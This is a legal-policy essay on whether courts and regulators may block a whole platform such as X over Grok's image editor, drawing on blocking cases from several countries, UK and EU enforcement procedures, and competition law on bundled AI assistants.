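In December 2012, Russian readers lost access to Vladimir Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing because it shared an IP address with a collection of stories about cannabis, which the drug control agency wanted blocked. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights observed that an ordinary lookup tool would have listed the other sites at that address, but Russian law did not require anyone to check. The Court held that an authority must ensure that a block "strictly targets the illegal content", whatever method providers use. It also criticised the lack of notice, court approval and any prior assessment of the side effects.

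On the same day, the court decided *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, about three opposition news sites that Russia had blocked in 2014. This case is closer to a block on X because the same sites carried both disputed and lawful material. Prosecutors objected to articles about protests and, on one site, to an image of a pamphlet, but officials did not identify the pages, so the owners could not remove them. The court held that a government must justify blocking a whole site separately from its case against the illegal content. A government that proved Grok undresses people would therefore still have to justify blocking all of X.

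Blocking X because of its image editor would be what *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia, OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (Voorhoof, 2020) calls excessive blocking, which means blocking a whole site because of one page or file. In *Bulgakov v. Russia* (2020), which the European Court of Human Rights decided the same day, the authorities kept a site blocked even after its owner had removed the prohibited item. *OOO Mediafokus v. Russia* (Voorhoof, 2023) describes a later violation, in which Russia blocked a media company's new website on the grounds that it mirrored the old one. If X turned off the editor, or moved to a new address without it, a government could hardly keep blocking it on the original evidence.

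These cases were easy to decide because Russia gave almost no reasons and, in *Flavus*, targeted its critics. A block would be much harder to challenge if the government had published tests and obtained a court order, and the company had ignored both.

### Pirated films and a Russian broadcaster

European courts have accepted some whole-site blocks. Two film companies asked the Austrian courts to make an internet provider, UPC Telekabel, block kino.to, which offered their films without permission. The provider argued that it had no dealings with the site and that users could get around any block. In *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law allowed the order, and attached two conditions:

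- The provider must not unnecessarily keep people from lawful information, so its measures must be "strictly targeted".
- The measures must prevent access to the illegal material, or at least make it difficult and seriously discourage people from trying.

The second condition does not require a perfect block, which answers the common objection that anyone can install a VPN. Users must also be able to go to court once they know what the provider has done. Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU in UPC Telekabel Wien* explains that the provider has to strike the balance first and a judge checks it later. A provider that faces penalties for blocking too little has a reason to block too much, and few people will sue over a blocked website.

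The Austrian court had asked about a site whose material was entirely or mostly unauthorised, so the judgment gives a regulator much more support for blocking a dedicated undressing site than for blocking a social network.

The EU's General Court went further in July 2022, when it upheld the EU's ban on the broadcaster RT France after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, partly because the ban was temporary and reversible. But the judges could examine RT France's single editorial line, whereas X has millions of authors.

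### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

A French court issued the most useful ruling for bundled AI features in a case that did not involve AI. In May 2024 riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French Pacific territory of about 270,000 people, while the French parliament was considering a bill to let more recent residents vote in local elections. Supporters of independence feared the change would weaken the vote of the indigenous Kanak people. Armed groups clashed, several people died, and roadblocks cut off parts of the territory.

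On 14 May 2024 the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, decided to block TikTok in New Caledonia, and the block lasted from 15 to 29 May. French emergency law lets the interior minister block online services that incite or glorify terrorism, but the government relied instead on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French judges developed during the First World War. It lets officials go beyond their normal powers when nothing else can meet an emergency.

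Two organisations and several individuals asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decision. In its ruling of 1 April 2025, the Conseil d'État (2025) began with a broad principle: freedom of expression now includes the freedom to use online services and speak on them. Officials may therefore normally shut down such a service only where a statute allows it. The Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*, an English summary of the ruling, sets out the conditions for doing so without one:

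1. The block must be essential for dealing with particularly serious events.
2. No technical alternative that does less harm to people's rights may be immediately available.
3. The block may last only as long as it takes to find such an alternative and put it in place.

The government met the first two conditions. The court accepted that the riots were exceptionally serious, that people had used TikTok to spread calls for violence, and that its algorithms had made those calls spread very quickly. It also accepted that officials had no narrower measure available on the first day.

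The government lost on the third. Attal had blocked all of TikTok indefinitely, with the length of the block depending only on how long the disorder continued, and had not committed the government to looking for a milder measure. The court named one possible alternative, blocking only certain functions of the network. *Prime Minister's TikTok ban in New Caledonia overturned as disproportionate infringement* (Blocman, 2025) notes that the government could have worked on this with TikTok.

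#### Why the feature comes first

Suppose TikTok's engineers had needed three days to turn off video recommendations in New Caledonia, and turning them off would have slowed the calls for violence enough. Under the court's test, the government could have blocked all of TikTok for about three days. It would then have had to restore the rest of the service, even if the riots went on for three more weeks.

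With Grok, the alternative to a block is already known, because X can change the feature itself, as it did in January 2026. A government applying the French test would not need time to look for an alternative, so it would have no reason for even a short block unless it needed to protect people while X made the change. It would first have to order X to turn off the editor.

The test is less clear if X refuses to turn off the editor. Turning it off would still be technically possible, so on a strict reading the government could never block X, and the most defiant companies would get the most protection. The more sensible reading is that an alternative counts only if the government can obtain it through an order and then penalties. The French court did not have to decide this because nobody had ordered TikTok to change a function.

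The ruling also sets conditions for acting without a statute in an emergency. A French prime minister could hardly rely on it to block X over fake nudes, because they do terrible harm to the people in them but do not stop a government from functioning. Parliament would have to pass a statute allowing the block. A court reviewing a block under that statute would probably still consider narrower measures, because proportionality requires it.

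#### What critics say about the ruling

The applicants won ten months after the block had ended. The same court had refused their request for an urgent suspension on 23 May 2024, while the block was still in force. According to La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia*, an account by one of the organisations that sued, the judge saw no urgency because other networks and media remained available and the government had promised to end the block soon. The final ruling ordered the state to pay €3,000 in costs to each of three sets of applicants, which would do little to deter a government that wants to block a network for two weeks.

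The legal scholar Marie Laur makes a more fundamental criticism in *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Parliament had already limited the executive's emergency power to block a service to cases of terrorism. By accepting a second, unwritten power alongside the statute, the court let the executive go beyond that limit.

The Conseil d'État answered that its case law on exceptional circumstances was well established and therefore foreseeable enough to satisfy the European Convention. That answer has some support, because the Strasbourg court has accepted judge-made rules as "law" since a 1979 case about English contempt of court. But Laur points out that French authorities had rarely used the doctrine since the Second World War. It dates from a 1918 case about a dismissed official, and it is hard to see how a TikTok user in Nouméa could have predicted from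 it that the prime minister could block the app. France might well lose before the Strasbourg court, which objected in *Cengiz* that no statute authorised the block on YouTube.

The government's evidence was also thin. La Quadrature du Net reports that when the court asked for examples of violent content, the government produced only screenshots of lawful posts, including videos denouncing police violence. Officials reportedly said they chose TikTok because its users resembled the rioters. This is one side's account. The final ruling found that people had spread incitement on TikTok, but it did not identify a single video. A regulator acting against Grok should be able to present much stronger evidence, since it can test the editor and give the court the results.

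The ruling is still more useful than its critics suggest, because a judge hearing the next urgent application can on the first day ask when the block will end and what the government is doing to replace it.

### Brazil: WhatsApp and then X

WhatsApp had about 100 million users in Brazil when judges there blocked it three times in 2015 and 2016 because it had not handed over information for criminal investigations.

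- In December 2015 a judge in São Paulo state ordered a 48-hour block. An appeal judge lifted it after about 12 hours, finding it unreasonable for millions of users to suffer because of the company's inaction.
- In May 2016 a judge in Sergipe ordered a 72-hour block, which lasted about a day.
- In July 2016 a judge in Rio de Janeiro state ordered a block that would last until WhatsApp complied. The president of the Supreme Court, Ricardo Lewandowski, lifted it within hours as disproportionate, noting that even courts used WhatsApp to notify people of decisions.

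Two political parties asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges could suspend an app at all. In May 2020 two justices, Rosa Weber and Edson Fachin, voted against letting judges suspend an app for refusing to break its own encryption. A third, Alexandre de Moraes, then asked for more time, and the court had still not finished the cases when Moraes suspended X four years later.

The suspension arose from the dispute over accounts, during which X had closed its Brazilian office. On 30 August 2024 Moraes ordered providers to block X until it obeyed the orders about those accounts, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension three days later. X met all three conditions, and service resumed after 39 days.

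The suspension of X is the best precedent for a regulator that wants to use a block as pressure. It got X to comply, and it ended when X did. X was able to meet every condition, whereas WhatsApp could not hand over its users' encrypted messages because it could not read them. X can turn off an image editor, so a block could pressure it to do so.

In other ways the Brazilian order went too far. Moraes threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. Luiz Fux, one of the justices who upheld the suspension, objected to penalising people who had taken no part in the case. The orders X had disobeyed restricted who could speak, including politicians and commentators, so the suspension also enforced restrictions on political speech. A block over fake nudes would not enforce such restrictions, but it would still silence the same people while it lasted.

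### Nigeria and India

Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021, days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari, and kept it blocked for seven months. The Court of Justice of ECOWAS, a group of West African states, ruled in July 2022 that the suspension was unlawful. The court treated access to Twitter as part of the right to freedom of expression, so Nigeria needed a law or a court order to block it and had neither. The court also told Nigeria not to repeat the suspension. As in the Turkish cases, the judges ruled against the government without having to weigh the harm done on Twitter against the loss of speech.

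In India, section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government block online material for reasons that include national security and public order. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld this power because officials must find a block necessary, give written reasons and normally let a committee hear the affected party. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), a challenge to the internet shutdown in Kashmir, the court ruled that the government must publish shutdown orders and may not suspend internet services indefinitely.

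These safeguards did little to protect TikTok's users. In June 2020 the Indian government used Section 69A to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on security grounds, and it later made the block permanent. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, and it never obtained a ruling on whether the ban was proportionate. In 2023 a court in Karnataka rejected Twitter's argument that the government could block individual posts but not whole accounts. But Section 69A does not list privacy or sexual abuse as grounds for blocking, so it would be an awkward basis for blocking X over fake nudes.

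### The United States: a million websites and a ban that survived

Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 that let its attorney general obtain court orders requiring internet providers to disable access to child abuse material. Stanford CIS's *Secret Pennsylvania ISP Blocking Struck Down* (2004) explains that the state needed to show only probable cause. The attorney general mostly sent providers informal notices instead of going to a judge. Providers tried to block about 400 sites and cut off more than 1.19 million others, or roughly 3,000 for each target. According to EFF's *Law "Blacked Out" More than a Million Legitimate Websites*, the innocent sites were blocked because they shared domain names or IP addresses with the targets. In a brief posted online by CDT (2018), the plaintiffs said more than 600,000 of these sites were still blocked at the time of the brief.

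A federal judge struck the law down in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004). ACLU's *Federal Court Strikes Down Pennsylvania Law* (2004), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, reports that the court also found the law ineffective against child abuse material. Nobody disputed that the material was illegal or that the state had an excellent reason to act. *Pappert* is therefore an important warning for the Grok case, where the aim is equally hard to dispute and could easily distract a court from how much else a block would remove.

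In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks that let children join. North Carolina had convicted Lester Packingham under the law for a Facebook post celebrating the dismissal of a traffic ticket. The justices unanimously overturned the conviction, and the majority described social media as "the modern public square". The majority added that a state could pass a narrower law against specific conduct, such as contacting a child. Choosing between a ban on using a network and a ban on specific conduct there is similar to choosing whether to block X or only turn off the editor.

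A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning in September 2020, when the Trump administration tried to ban WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Many Chinese Americans had no other practical way to talk to relatives in China, where the government blocks most alternatives. The judge stopped the ban hours before it was due to begin, partly because the administration had not shown why it needed a ban rather than narrower steps, such as keeping WeChat off government devices.

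The government won in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the American business or lose access to app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because China could otherwise obtain data about 170 million American users. TikTok had proposed milder measures, but under the standard the court applied, the government did not have to choose the least restrictive one. That standard is much more favorable to governments than the French ruling. But the court stressed that its decision was narrow and relied on foreign control and data collection, not on anything people posted or made. The decision therefore gives little help to an official who wants to block an American network over images.

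### How long users wait for a ruling

Turkey blocked Twitter and YouTube in March 2014. Its Constitutional Court ruled against the Twitter block about two weeks later, though most users wait much longer for such a ruling.

| Block | Duration | First successful ruling on its legality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WeChat, United States, 2020 | Never took effect | Before it was due to begin |
| WhatsApp, Brazil, December 2015 | About 12 hours | While it was in force |
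| Twitter, Turkey, 2014 | About two weeks | While it was in force |
| TikTok, New Caledonia, 2024 | Two weeks | Ten months after it ended |
| Twitter, Nigeria, 2021 | Seven months | Six months after it ended |
| YouTube, Turkey, 2008 | Two and a half years | Five years after it ended |

Only the first three rulings gave users anything back. A right to challenge a block helps little unless a judge can hear the case within days. Requiring a court's approval before a block starts avoids most of this problem.

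### A request to block X

In a hypothetical country, five million people use X, and a law lets a court block any service that disobeys a safety order. A court has ordered X to stop its image editor, which runs entirely inside the platform, from altering photographs of people, and X has refused. Sixty days later, the editor still carries out 240 of the regulator's 300 test requests for fake nudes, and X owes €6 million in penalties. The regulator asks the court to make internet providers block x.com until X complies.

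| Question for the court | Main precedents | The request against X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a statute allow a block on the whole service? | *Cengiz*, Nigeria | Yes |
| Is there current evidence of serious harm? | New Caledonia | Yes, from the regulator's tests |
| Has the regulator first tried to change the feature? | New Caledonia, *Packingham* | Yes |
| Have milder ways of making the company obey failed? | WhatsApp, WeChat | Unclear: nobody has tried to collect the penalties |
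| Would the block prevent or seriously discourage the abuse? | *UPC Telekabel* | Partly |
| Has the regulator justified the loss of lawful speech separately? | *Flavus*, WeChat | No |
| Does the method spare unrelated websites? | *Kharitonov*, *Pappert* | Yes, if providers block only the name |
| Does the block have an end date, and end sooner if X complies? | New Caledonia, *Bulgakov* | It ends if X complies, but has no end date |
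| Can X and its users be heard quickly? | *UPC Telekabel*, *Cengiz* | X can, but the request does not mention users |

The court should refuse the request as it stands. The regulator could easily fix part of it by asking for a seven-day block, with a new hearing before any extension and a right for users to take part. The questions about milder measures, effectiveness and lawful speech would be harder to resolve.

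The regulator has a good case on all three. The women in the photographs have rights, and some of them will stop posting on X if strangers keep replying with fake nudes, so leaving X alone also reduces speech. Governments have a duty to protect them. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had placed a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and the Strasbourg court found that Finland had failed to protect the boy because its law gave the police no way to identify who did it. An international declaration that the same court cited in *Kharitonov* compares whole-site blocks to banning a newspaper, but it gives protecting children from sexual abuse as an example of a possible justification. X could also end the block within hours by turning off a single function. If the court never allows a block, X can treat every order as optional.

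X's users could answer that they have not disobeyed anyone. A block would cut them off from their contacts and audience to put pressure on a company they don't control, which is what troubled the Brazilian judge who restored WhatsApp. It would also protect the women less than it seems to, because people abroad could still use the editor on the women's photographs and post the results to the rest of the world. The women would need a VPN to see the pictures on X or report them. And if one government used this power against fake nudes, the next could use it during an election or a wave of protests.

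The users have the better argument for now, because the regulator has not tried to collect the €6 million. It could ask the court to seize what local advertisers owe X, or to forbid them to buy more advertising, and neither step would remove lawful posts. If X still refused after that, and people were still using the editor to undress others on a large scale, a seven-day block would be defensible. The court should decide on each extension based on what the previous seven days achieved. If X shows no sign of complying after several weeks, and people are still making the images from abroad or through VPNs, the block is mainly hurting X's users and the court should let it lapse.

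## The steps for obtaining a block in the UK and the EU

In both the UK and the EU, a judge can block access to a platform that breaks online safety law. Ofcom calls the UK orders business disruption measures, and the EU's version is in the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under both laws, a block is a last resort.

### Britain: payment firms before internet providers

Ofcom has to ask a court, usually the High Court, for an order against other businesses because it can't block a service itself. Under section 144 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the court can make a service restriction order against companies that support the offending service, such as payment firms, advertising networks and search engines. An access restriction order, under section 146, applies to companies that connect users to the service, such as internet providers and app stores. Either order can bind companies outside Britain.

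For both orders, Ofcom normally has to show that the platform has broken one of its duties, that the failure is continuing, and that at least one of these is true:

- the platform has not taken the steps that Ofcom ordered in a final decision;
- the platform has not paid a fine, in a case where the decision ordered no steps;
- the platform would probably ignore such steps if Ofcom ordered them;
- the risk or circumstances justify applying before Ofcom has made a decision or checked whether the platform obeyed it.

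There is a separate route for platforms that keep disobeying a formal notice about terrorist or child abuse material.

To obtain a block, Ofcom must also show under section 146 of the Online Safety Act 2023 that an order against the supporting firms has failed to prevent significant harm to people in the UK, or probably would fail. Ofcom can therefore skip that order if it has a good reason, for example that a forum run by volunteers has no payments or advertising to cut off. X depends on both, so a judge would probably ask why Ofcom had not tried cutting them off first.

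The judge must also find the block appropriate for preventing significant harm and proportionate to the risk, after considering the rights of the platform, the internet providers and British users. The order needs an end date. As far as possible, it must affect only people in the UK and avoid disrupting other internet services, which is a strong argument against blocking a shared IP address.

In urgent cases, Ofcom can seek an interim version of either order. It then has to show that the platform is probably breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to wait for proof. The judge must also find a plausible case for the full order. Under section 147 of the Online Safety Act 2023, an interim block ends on a set date or when the judge decides the full application, whichever comes first. Ofcom can apply without telling the platform if the judge agrees that this is appropriate.

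Ofcom's *Online safety enforcement guidance* says Ofcom is unlikely to seek these orders routinely. It gives the example of a platform that has ignored a final decision and refuses to engage as a case where Ofcom might do so. Ofcom normally warns the platform before applying, but section 146 does not require anyone to warn users. The judge must consider users' rights, yet many users might not learn of the case until the block takes effect.

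Ofcom can fine a platform and seek a block for the same failure. However, either step rules out a criminal prosecution, as SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act* points out.

### The suicide forum

Ofcom came close to applying for a block in its first investigation of a single service under the Act. The service, which Ofcom has not named, was an online suicide forum run from the United States. Campaigners have linked it to more than 130 deaths in the UK.

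| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 April 2025 | Ofcom opens its investigation |
| 1 July 2025 | The forum geoblocks people with UK internet addresses |
| 4 November 2025 | The charity Samaritans gives Ofcom evidence that people in the UK can still reach it |
| February 2026 | Ofcom provisionally finds a breach |
| 13 May 2026 | Ofcom fines the provider £950,000 and orders changes by 28 May |
| 20 July 2026 | Ofcom announces that it has no grounds to seek a block |

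The geoblock was faulty from the start. The forum's landing page at first told British visitors how to get around it. Samaritans then found a copy of the site at another address that opened normally in the UK. After that copy went offline, registered members in Britain could still log in without a VPN. Antoniou (2026) explains in *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* that these gaps kept the forum subject to British law.

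In May, Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) recorded that the breach was continuing and that Ofcom was preparing a court application. The forum then closed the login route. People using VPNs could still get in, as could a very small number of existing members, for technical reasons that didn't appear to be the forum's doing. But Ofcom found no further change that would keep out more people in Britain without affecting users worldwide, which the Act does not cover. The breach had ended, so Ofcom could not apply for a block.

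The provider had not removed the illegal material for users in the rest of the world or paid the fine. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* that campaigners condemned the outcome.

Ofcom could probably have applied earlier. By November 2025 it had checked the Samaritans evidence for itself, and the Act allows an application before a final decision when the danger is serious enough. It chose to reach that decision first, and the forum used the extra time to fix the fault.

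The threat of a block still seems to have had some effect. A message on the forum's homepage, which Computer Weekly quotes, called the geoblock a "proactive" decision. It also mentioned the risk of "criminal liability or service disruption" from the British authorities, which suggests the forum was responding to them. Major search engines also removed links to the forum without a court order.

A company facing an application can therefore defeat it by fixing just enough before the hearing. That is a good result if the fix lasts, but if it doesn't, Ofcom has to show a new failure, because the Act has no conditional order that would take effect automatically when a site removed its geoblock. An unpaid fine is not enough to obtain a block either, because section 144 lists non-payment as a ground only alongside a continuing breach.

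### What Ofcom wants to change

Ofcom and the government are reviewing these powers. In a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, set out Ofcom's ideas:

- let a court make an order in advance against a site that has stopped breaking the law but could easily start again;
- allow an order for an unpaid fine alone;
- allow interim orders when Ofcom has grounds to suspect a breach and the matter is urgent, because proving a likely breach takes about as much evidence as a full order;
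- make it clear that an order can extend to copies of a site without a new hearing;
- consider letting Ofcom itself require a platform to take urgent temporary action.

Ofcom's difficulty in collecting fines is a clear argument for blocking providers that don't pay. It had issued 31 fines, worth more than £7 million, but only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. However, most of these providers are small and based abroad. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay and to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue. Parliament could limit the new power to providers without such assets, so that users don't lose access to a large network over a debt that bailiffs could collect.

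Advance orders also make more sense for a suicide forum than for X. A standing order to block the forum puts little lawful speech at risk, while a similar order against X would leave millions of users dependent on one company's good behaviour. The lower threshold for interim orders is more dangerous, since Ofcom might meet it soon after opening an investigation. Open Rights Group's *Access denied*, written when the Act was still a draft, warned that a government could use temporary orders to block social networks when public opinion turned against it. A judge would still have to approve each order, but would have less evidence to test Ofcom's suspicion.

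In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2026) argues more broadly that companies must be able to predict what the law requires of them, and opposes giving Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel". A platform that still faces a block after doing everything Ofcom asked could fairly raise the same objection.

The last idea on Ofcom's list would help most with AI features. It would let Ofcom suspend the image editor as early as it can now seek an urgent order against X's advertisers or internet providers. Because Ofcom would be acting before it had proved a breach, the power would need a short time limit and a quick appeal.

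Griffiths's letter shows that the limits Ofcom faced in July still applied in October. The Lords committee was still taking evidence when Smith wrote on 9 November.

### The EU: an Irish judge and a four-week limit

The EU's procedure is slower, and it would run through Dublin. Article 51(3) of the DSA, in the text published by the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), gives the power to seek a block to the national regulator where the platform has its main EU base. For X, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. But only the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk that are central to the Grok case. Article 82 connects the two by letting the Commission ask the national regulator to start the blocking procedure:

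1. The Commission uses all its own powers, and the breach continues. It must be causing serious harm that no other power under EU or national law can prevent.
2. The Commission invites written comments from interested parties, who have at least 14 working days to reply.
3. The Irish regulator requires the company's management to adopt a plan for ending the breach, carry it out and report back.
4. If that fails, and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the regulator asks an Irish judge to restrict access temporarily.
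5. The judge can restrict access for four weeks and allow the regulator to extend this by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions.

Before each extension, the regulator must confirm that the company still has not fixed the problem and that the block does not unduly restrict access to lawful information. It has to consider how many people have lost the service and whether they have adequate alternatives. A long block is therefore hardest to justify for the networks people depend on most.

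The EU also protects users better than Britain in one respect. Anyone who can show a legitimate interest may take part in the court case, so a cartoonist who relies on X for an audience could ask to be heard.

It is less clear how the order would work outside Ireland. Article 51(3) does not specify whether the judge should direct the order at the platform, internet providers or both, or how an Irish order would bind a provider in Spain. If the order did not bind providers outside Ireland, the Commission could complete the procedure and block access only for Ireland's roughly five million people.

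The Commission does not appear to have ever used Article 82 against a very large online platform. During riots in France in July 2023, however, Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, suggested that the EU could ban platforms that failed to remove calls to violence. Dozens of civil society groups objected, and Breton replied that a suspension would be a last resort and a matter for the courts. The steps in Article 51(3) support his reply much better than his original suggestion. The final DSA text from the Council of the European Union requires the Commission to review, by November 2027, how well the law's enforcement works.

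### Where a case about Grok would stall

Suppose Ofcom and the Commission each conclude that X has broken the law, but only through Grok's image editor. The rest of X complies.

| Requirement | UK | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier enforcement | Ofcom can apply before a decision if the danger is serious enough | The Commission must have used all its powers |
| Continuing breach | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | Significant harm to people in the UK | Serious harm, and a crime that threatens life or safety |
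| Milder measures | Orders against supporting firms have failed or would probably fail | No other EU or national power can prevent the harm |
| Length | The judge sets an end date | Four weeks, with limited extensions |

In Britain, the application would most likely fail because X could end the breach at any time. It could switch off the editor for British users, even on the morning of the hearing. It might also have to keep illegal images from those users, because its duties cover any they encounter on the platform, wherever the images were made. If X did both, Ofcom would have no case, even though people abroad could still make fake nudes of British women.

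If X did nothing, Ofcom would have a reasonable chance of getting an order against advertisers or payment firms. A block would be much harder to get, because the judge would have to weigh its effect on millions of lawful users against a fault in one function, under the human rights test that already governs such cases.

The Commission would fail at a much earlier step. It has not made a decision on Grok or ordered interim measures, so it has hardly begun to exhaust its powers. Before asking for a block, it would also have to show that no other law could prevent the harm, which is unusually difficult for an AI feature because so many laws apply. The AI Office can order corrections to Grok, the Irish data protection regulator can restrict its use of photographs, and a Dutch court has already banned some of its output.

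Another obstacle is that the crime must be one against life or safety. The DSA's recitals use nearly the same phrase elsewhere and give child sexual abuse offences as an example, so realistic sexual images of children would probably qualify. Fake nudes of adults are less certain to qualify. They can lead to stalking and suicide, but a judge might class the offence as one against privacy or dignity. A 2024 directive on violence against women also gives EU countries until June 2027 to make sharing such fakes a crime. The Commission would therefore have to build its case mainly on images of children, although most of the known victims are adult women.

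### Can "service" mean one function?

A court could avoid most of these problems if it could restrict access to the image editor alone. In Britain, sections 144 and 146 let the court target a service "or part of it". An image editor is plainly part of X, so the court doesn't have to stretch the meaning of "service" to cover it.

The definitions in the Online Safety Act 2023 give little support to treating the editor as a separate service. A user-to-user service is one where people can encounter what other users post, and the editor only alters pictures. The Act treats a user-to-user service that includes a search engine as one "combined service", so Parliament apparently saw an added function as part of the service around it.

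Internet providers and app stores have no technical way to separate Grok from the rest of X, so they could not carry out an order to block part of the service, even though the order would be lawful.

The EU's wording is less direct. Under Article 51(3), the judge is to restrict access to "the service concerned by the infringement". Only if that is not technically feasible is the judge to restrict access to the "online interface", such as a website or app. This sequence suggests that a service can be smaller than the website it appears on. The DSA's definition of an online interface also includes part of a website, so a judge could use either term to justify restricting only the editor.

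There is a good argument against reading "service" so narrowly. The DSA regulates services that carry or store information for users, and a tool that generates pictures does not fit that description well. The Act's definition of an online platform also distinguishes a "service" from a minor "feature" or "functionality" within one, and the lawmakers used neither of those terms in Article 51(3). A judge could still limit the block to the tool by relying on the rule that a restriction must not unduly block lawful information, but the order would have to bind X itself.

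British law may offer a better way to reach X's image editor, through xAI, the company that supplies it. Section 144 covers any business that "facilitates the provision of the regulated service (or part of it)", directly or indirectly. xAI is a separate company from the one that runs X in Britain. Ofcom could argue that xAI is a supporting firm, like a payment company, and ask the court to make it withdraw the editor from X for British users. In an emergency, Ofcom could seek an interim order before finishing its investigation.

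The argument is untested, and X would have reasonable replies. The examples in section 144 are payment firms, search engines, other platforms and advertising services, none of which builds a platform's own features. A judge might think Ofcom was using the section to redesign X without first making a decision against X. The group could move Grok into the company that runs X, leaving no separate supplier for an order to bind. xAI is in the United States, where a British order would be hard to enforce.

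Even so, the wording seems broad enough, and the order would not affect anyone's posts or messages. It would work better against a messaging app that rents its AI model from an unrelated company, because that supplier would have little reason to defy a British court to protect a customer's image editor.

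## Separating the AI feature from the service

Grok would be much easier to order out of X if the companies had not joined the two so closely. Authorities could loosen the connection in several ways:

- an off switch, with which each user can remove the AI feature;
- off by default, so that the feature appears only for people who ask for it;
- a choice of assistants, which opens the platform to other companies' AI;
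- a version of the service without the AI;
- a separate app, with no AI inside the platform at all.

Most of the relevant law comes from competition authorities. They investigate whether Meta AI is pushing ChatGPT out of the market, not whether either product harms anyone, so their remedies fit some harms much better than others.

### When bundling becomes illegal tying

EU competition law prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. One form of abuse is tying, which means making customers who want one product take another with it. The model case concerns Windows Media Player, which Microsoft included in every copy of Windows. The European Commission found this unlawful in 2004, and the EU court now called the General Court agreed in 2007. The test has four steps:

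1. **Two products.** There must be separate demand for the second product. Companies such as RealNetworks supplied media players on their own, so a player was not just a part of Windows.
2. **Dominance in the first.** Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers.
3. **No real choice.** Customers could not get Windows without the player. Microsoft replied that nobody had to pay extra for it or use it, but the court held that this made no difference.
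4. **Harm to competition.** Because nearly every new computer had Microsoft's player, music and video companies had a reason to favour its format even if a rival's player was better.

A company can still defend the tie by showing that the benefits outweigh the harm, which Microsoft failed to do. In 2024 the Commission applied the same reasoning to a social network when it fined Meta €798 million, partly for tying its classified ads service, Marketplace, to Facebook.

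### What Microsoft's customers did with the choice

The European Commission made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without Windows Media Player, but few customers bought it. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, so buyers had little reason to choose the one with fewer features. By April 2006, Microsoft had sold 1,787 copies of the reduced version in Europe, against about 35.5 million of the ordinary one.

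The Commission tried a different remedy for Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. From March 2010, European users saw a screen that offered a choice of browsers, and by November they had downloaded 84 million browsers through it. Internet Explorer lost market share in the following years, but Google's Chrome was also gaining in countries without the screen, so it's hard to say how much the screen contributed. Microsoft failed to show the screen to about 15 million users between May 2011 and July 2012, and the Commission fined the company €561 million.

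In September 2025 Microsoft promised to sell Office without Teams, its workplace chat app, at a lower price, which gives businesses a reason to choose that version. Meta can't offer a similar discount because WhatsApp is already free. But people who are tired of seeing Meta AI don't need a discount to turn it off, so an off switch would probably attract more people than the reduced version of Windows did.

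### The icon that WhatsApp users cannot remove

Since March 2025, WhatsApp users in Italy have had a coloured circle that opens a chat with Meta AI and an "Ask Meta AI" prompt in the search bar. When Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), opened an investigation that July, it found that users apparently could not remove either. They could add ChatGPT as a contact, but Meta AI was still in the best position.

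AGCM's case followed the Microsoft test. Messaging and answering questions meet different needs, and Meta also offers its assistant on a separate website. About 90% of Italians used WhatsApp every month, compared with 47% for Telegram. Users could not get WhatsApp without the assistant, which gave Meta AI millions of potential users almost at once. AGCM also worried that people would find it hard to switch later, because Meta AI remembers what they tell it and gives more useful answers over time.

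The evidence of harm to competition was the weakest part of AGCM's case. AGCM cited a survey of 1,300 American adults in which Meta AI's share of users rose from 16% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, level with ChatGPT. Bundling may well have contributed to that rise, but people can use both assistants, so the survey does not show that ChatGPT lost users. AGCM was only opening a case, however, so it needed to show only that harm was possible.

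AGCM never reached a decision on the icon. In November 2025, it widened the case to cover new Meta AI tools in WhatsApp and new terms that shut out rival chatbots, according to its *The Italian Competition Authority opens procedure for the adoption of interim measures* (2025). The December order focused on the rivals, though Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* reports that it would also have stopped Meta from making Meta AI more prominent. AGCM closed the whole case in June 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*, AGCM had lost the power to apply EU competition law in this case when the Commission extended its own case to Italy.

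The European Commission's announcement extending its case, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, describes the exclusion of rivals and raises no objection to the icon. *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026) is therefore only half right in describing the case as covering "the same issue". The Commission could still take up the icon, but for now neither authority seems to be pursuing the complaint that matters most to someone who doesn't want the assistant.

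### Rival chatbots lose access to WhatsApp

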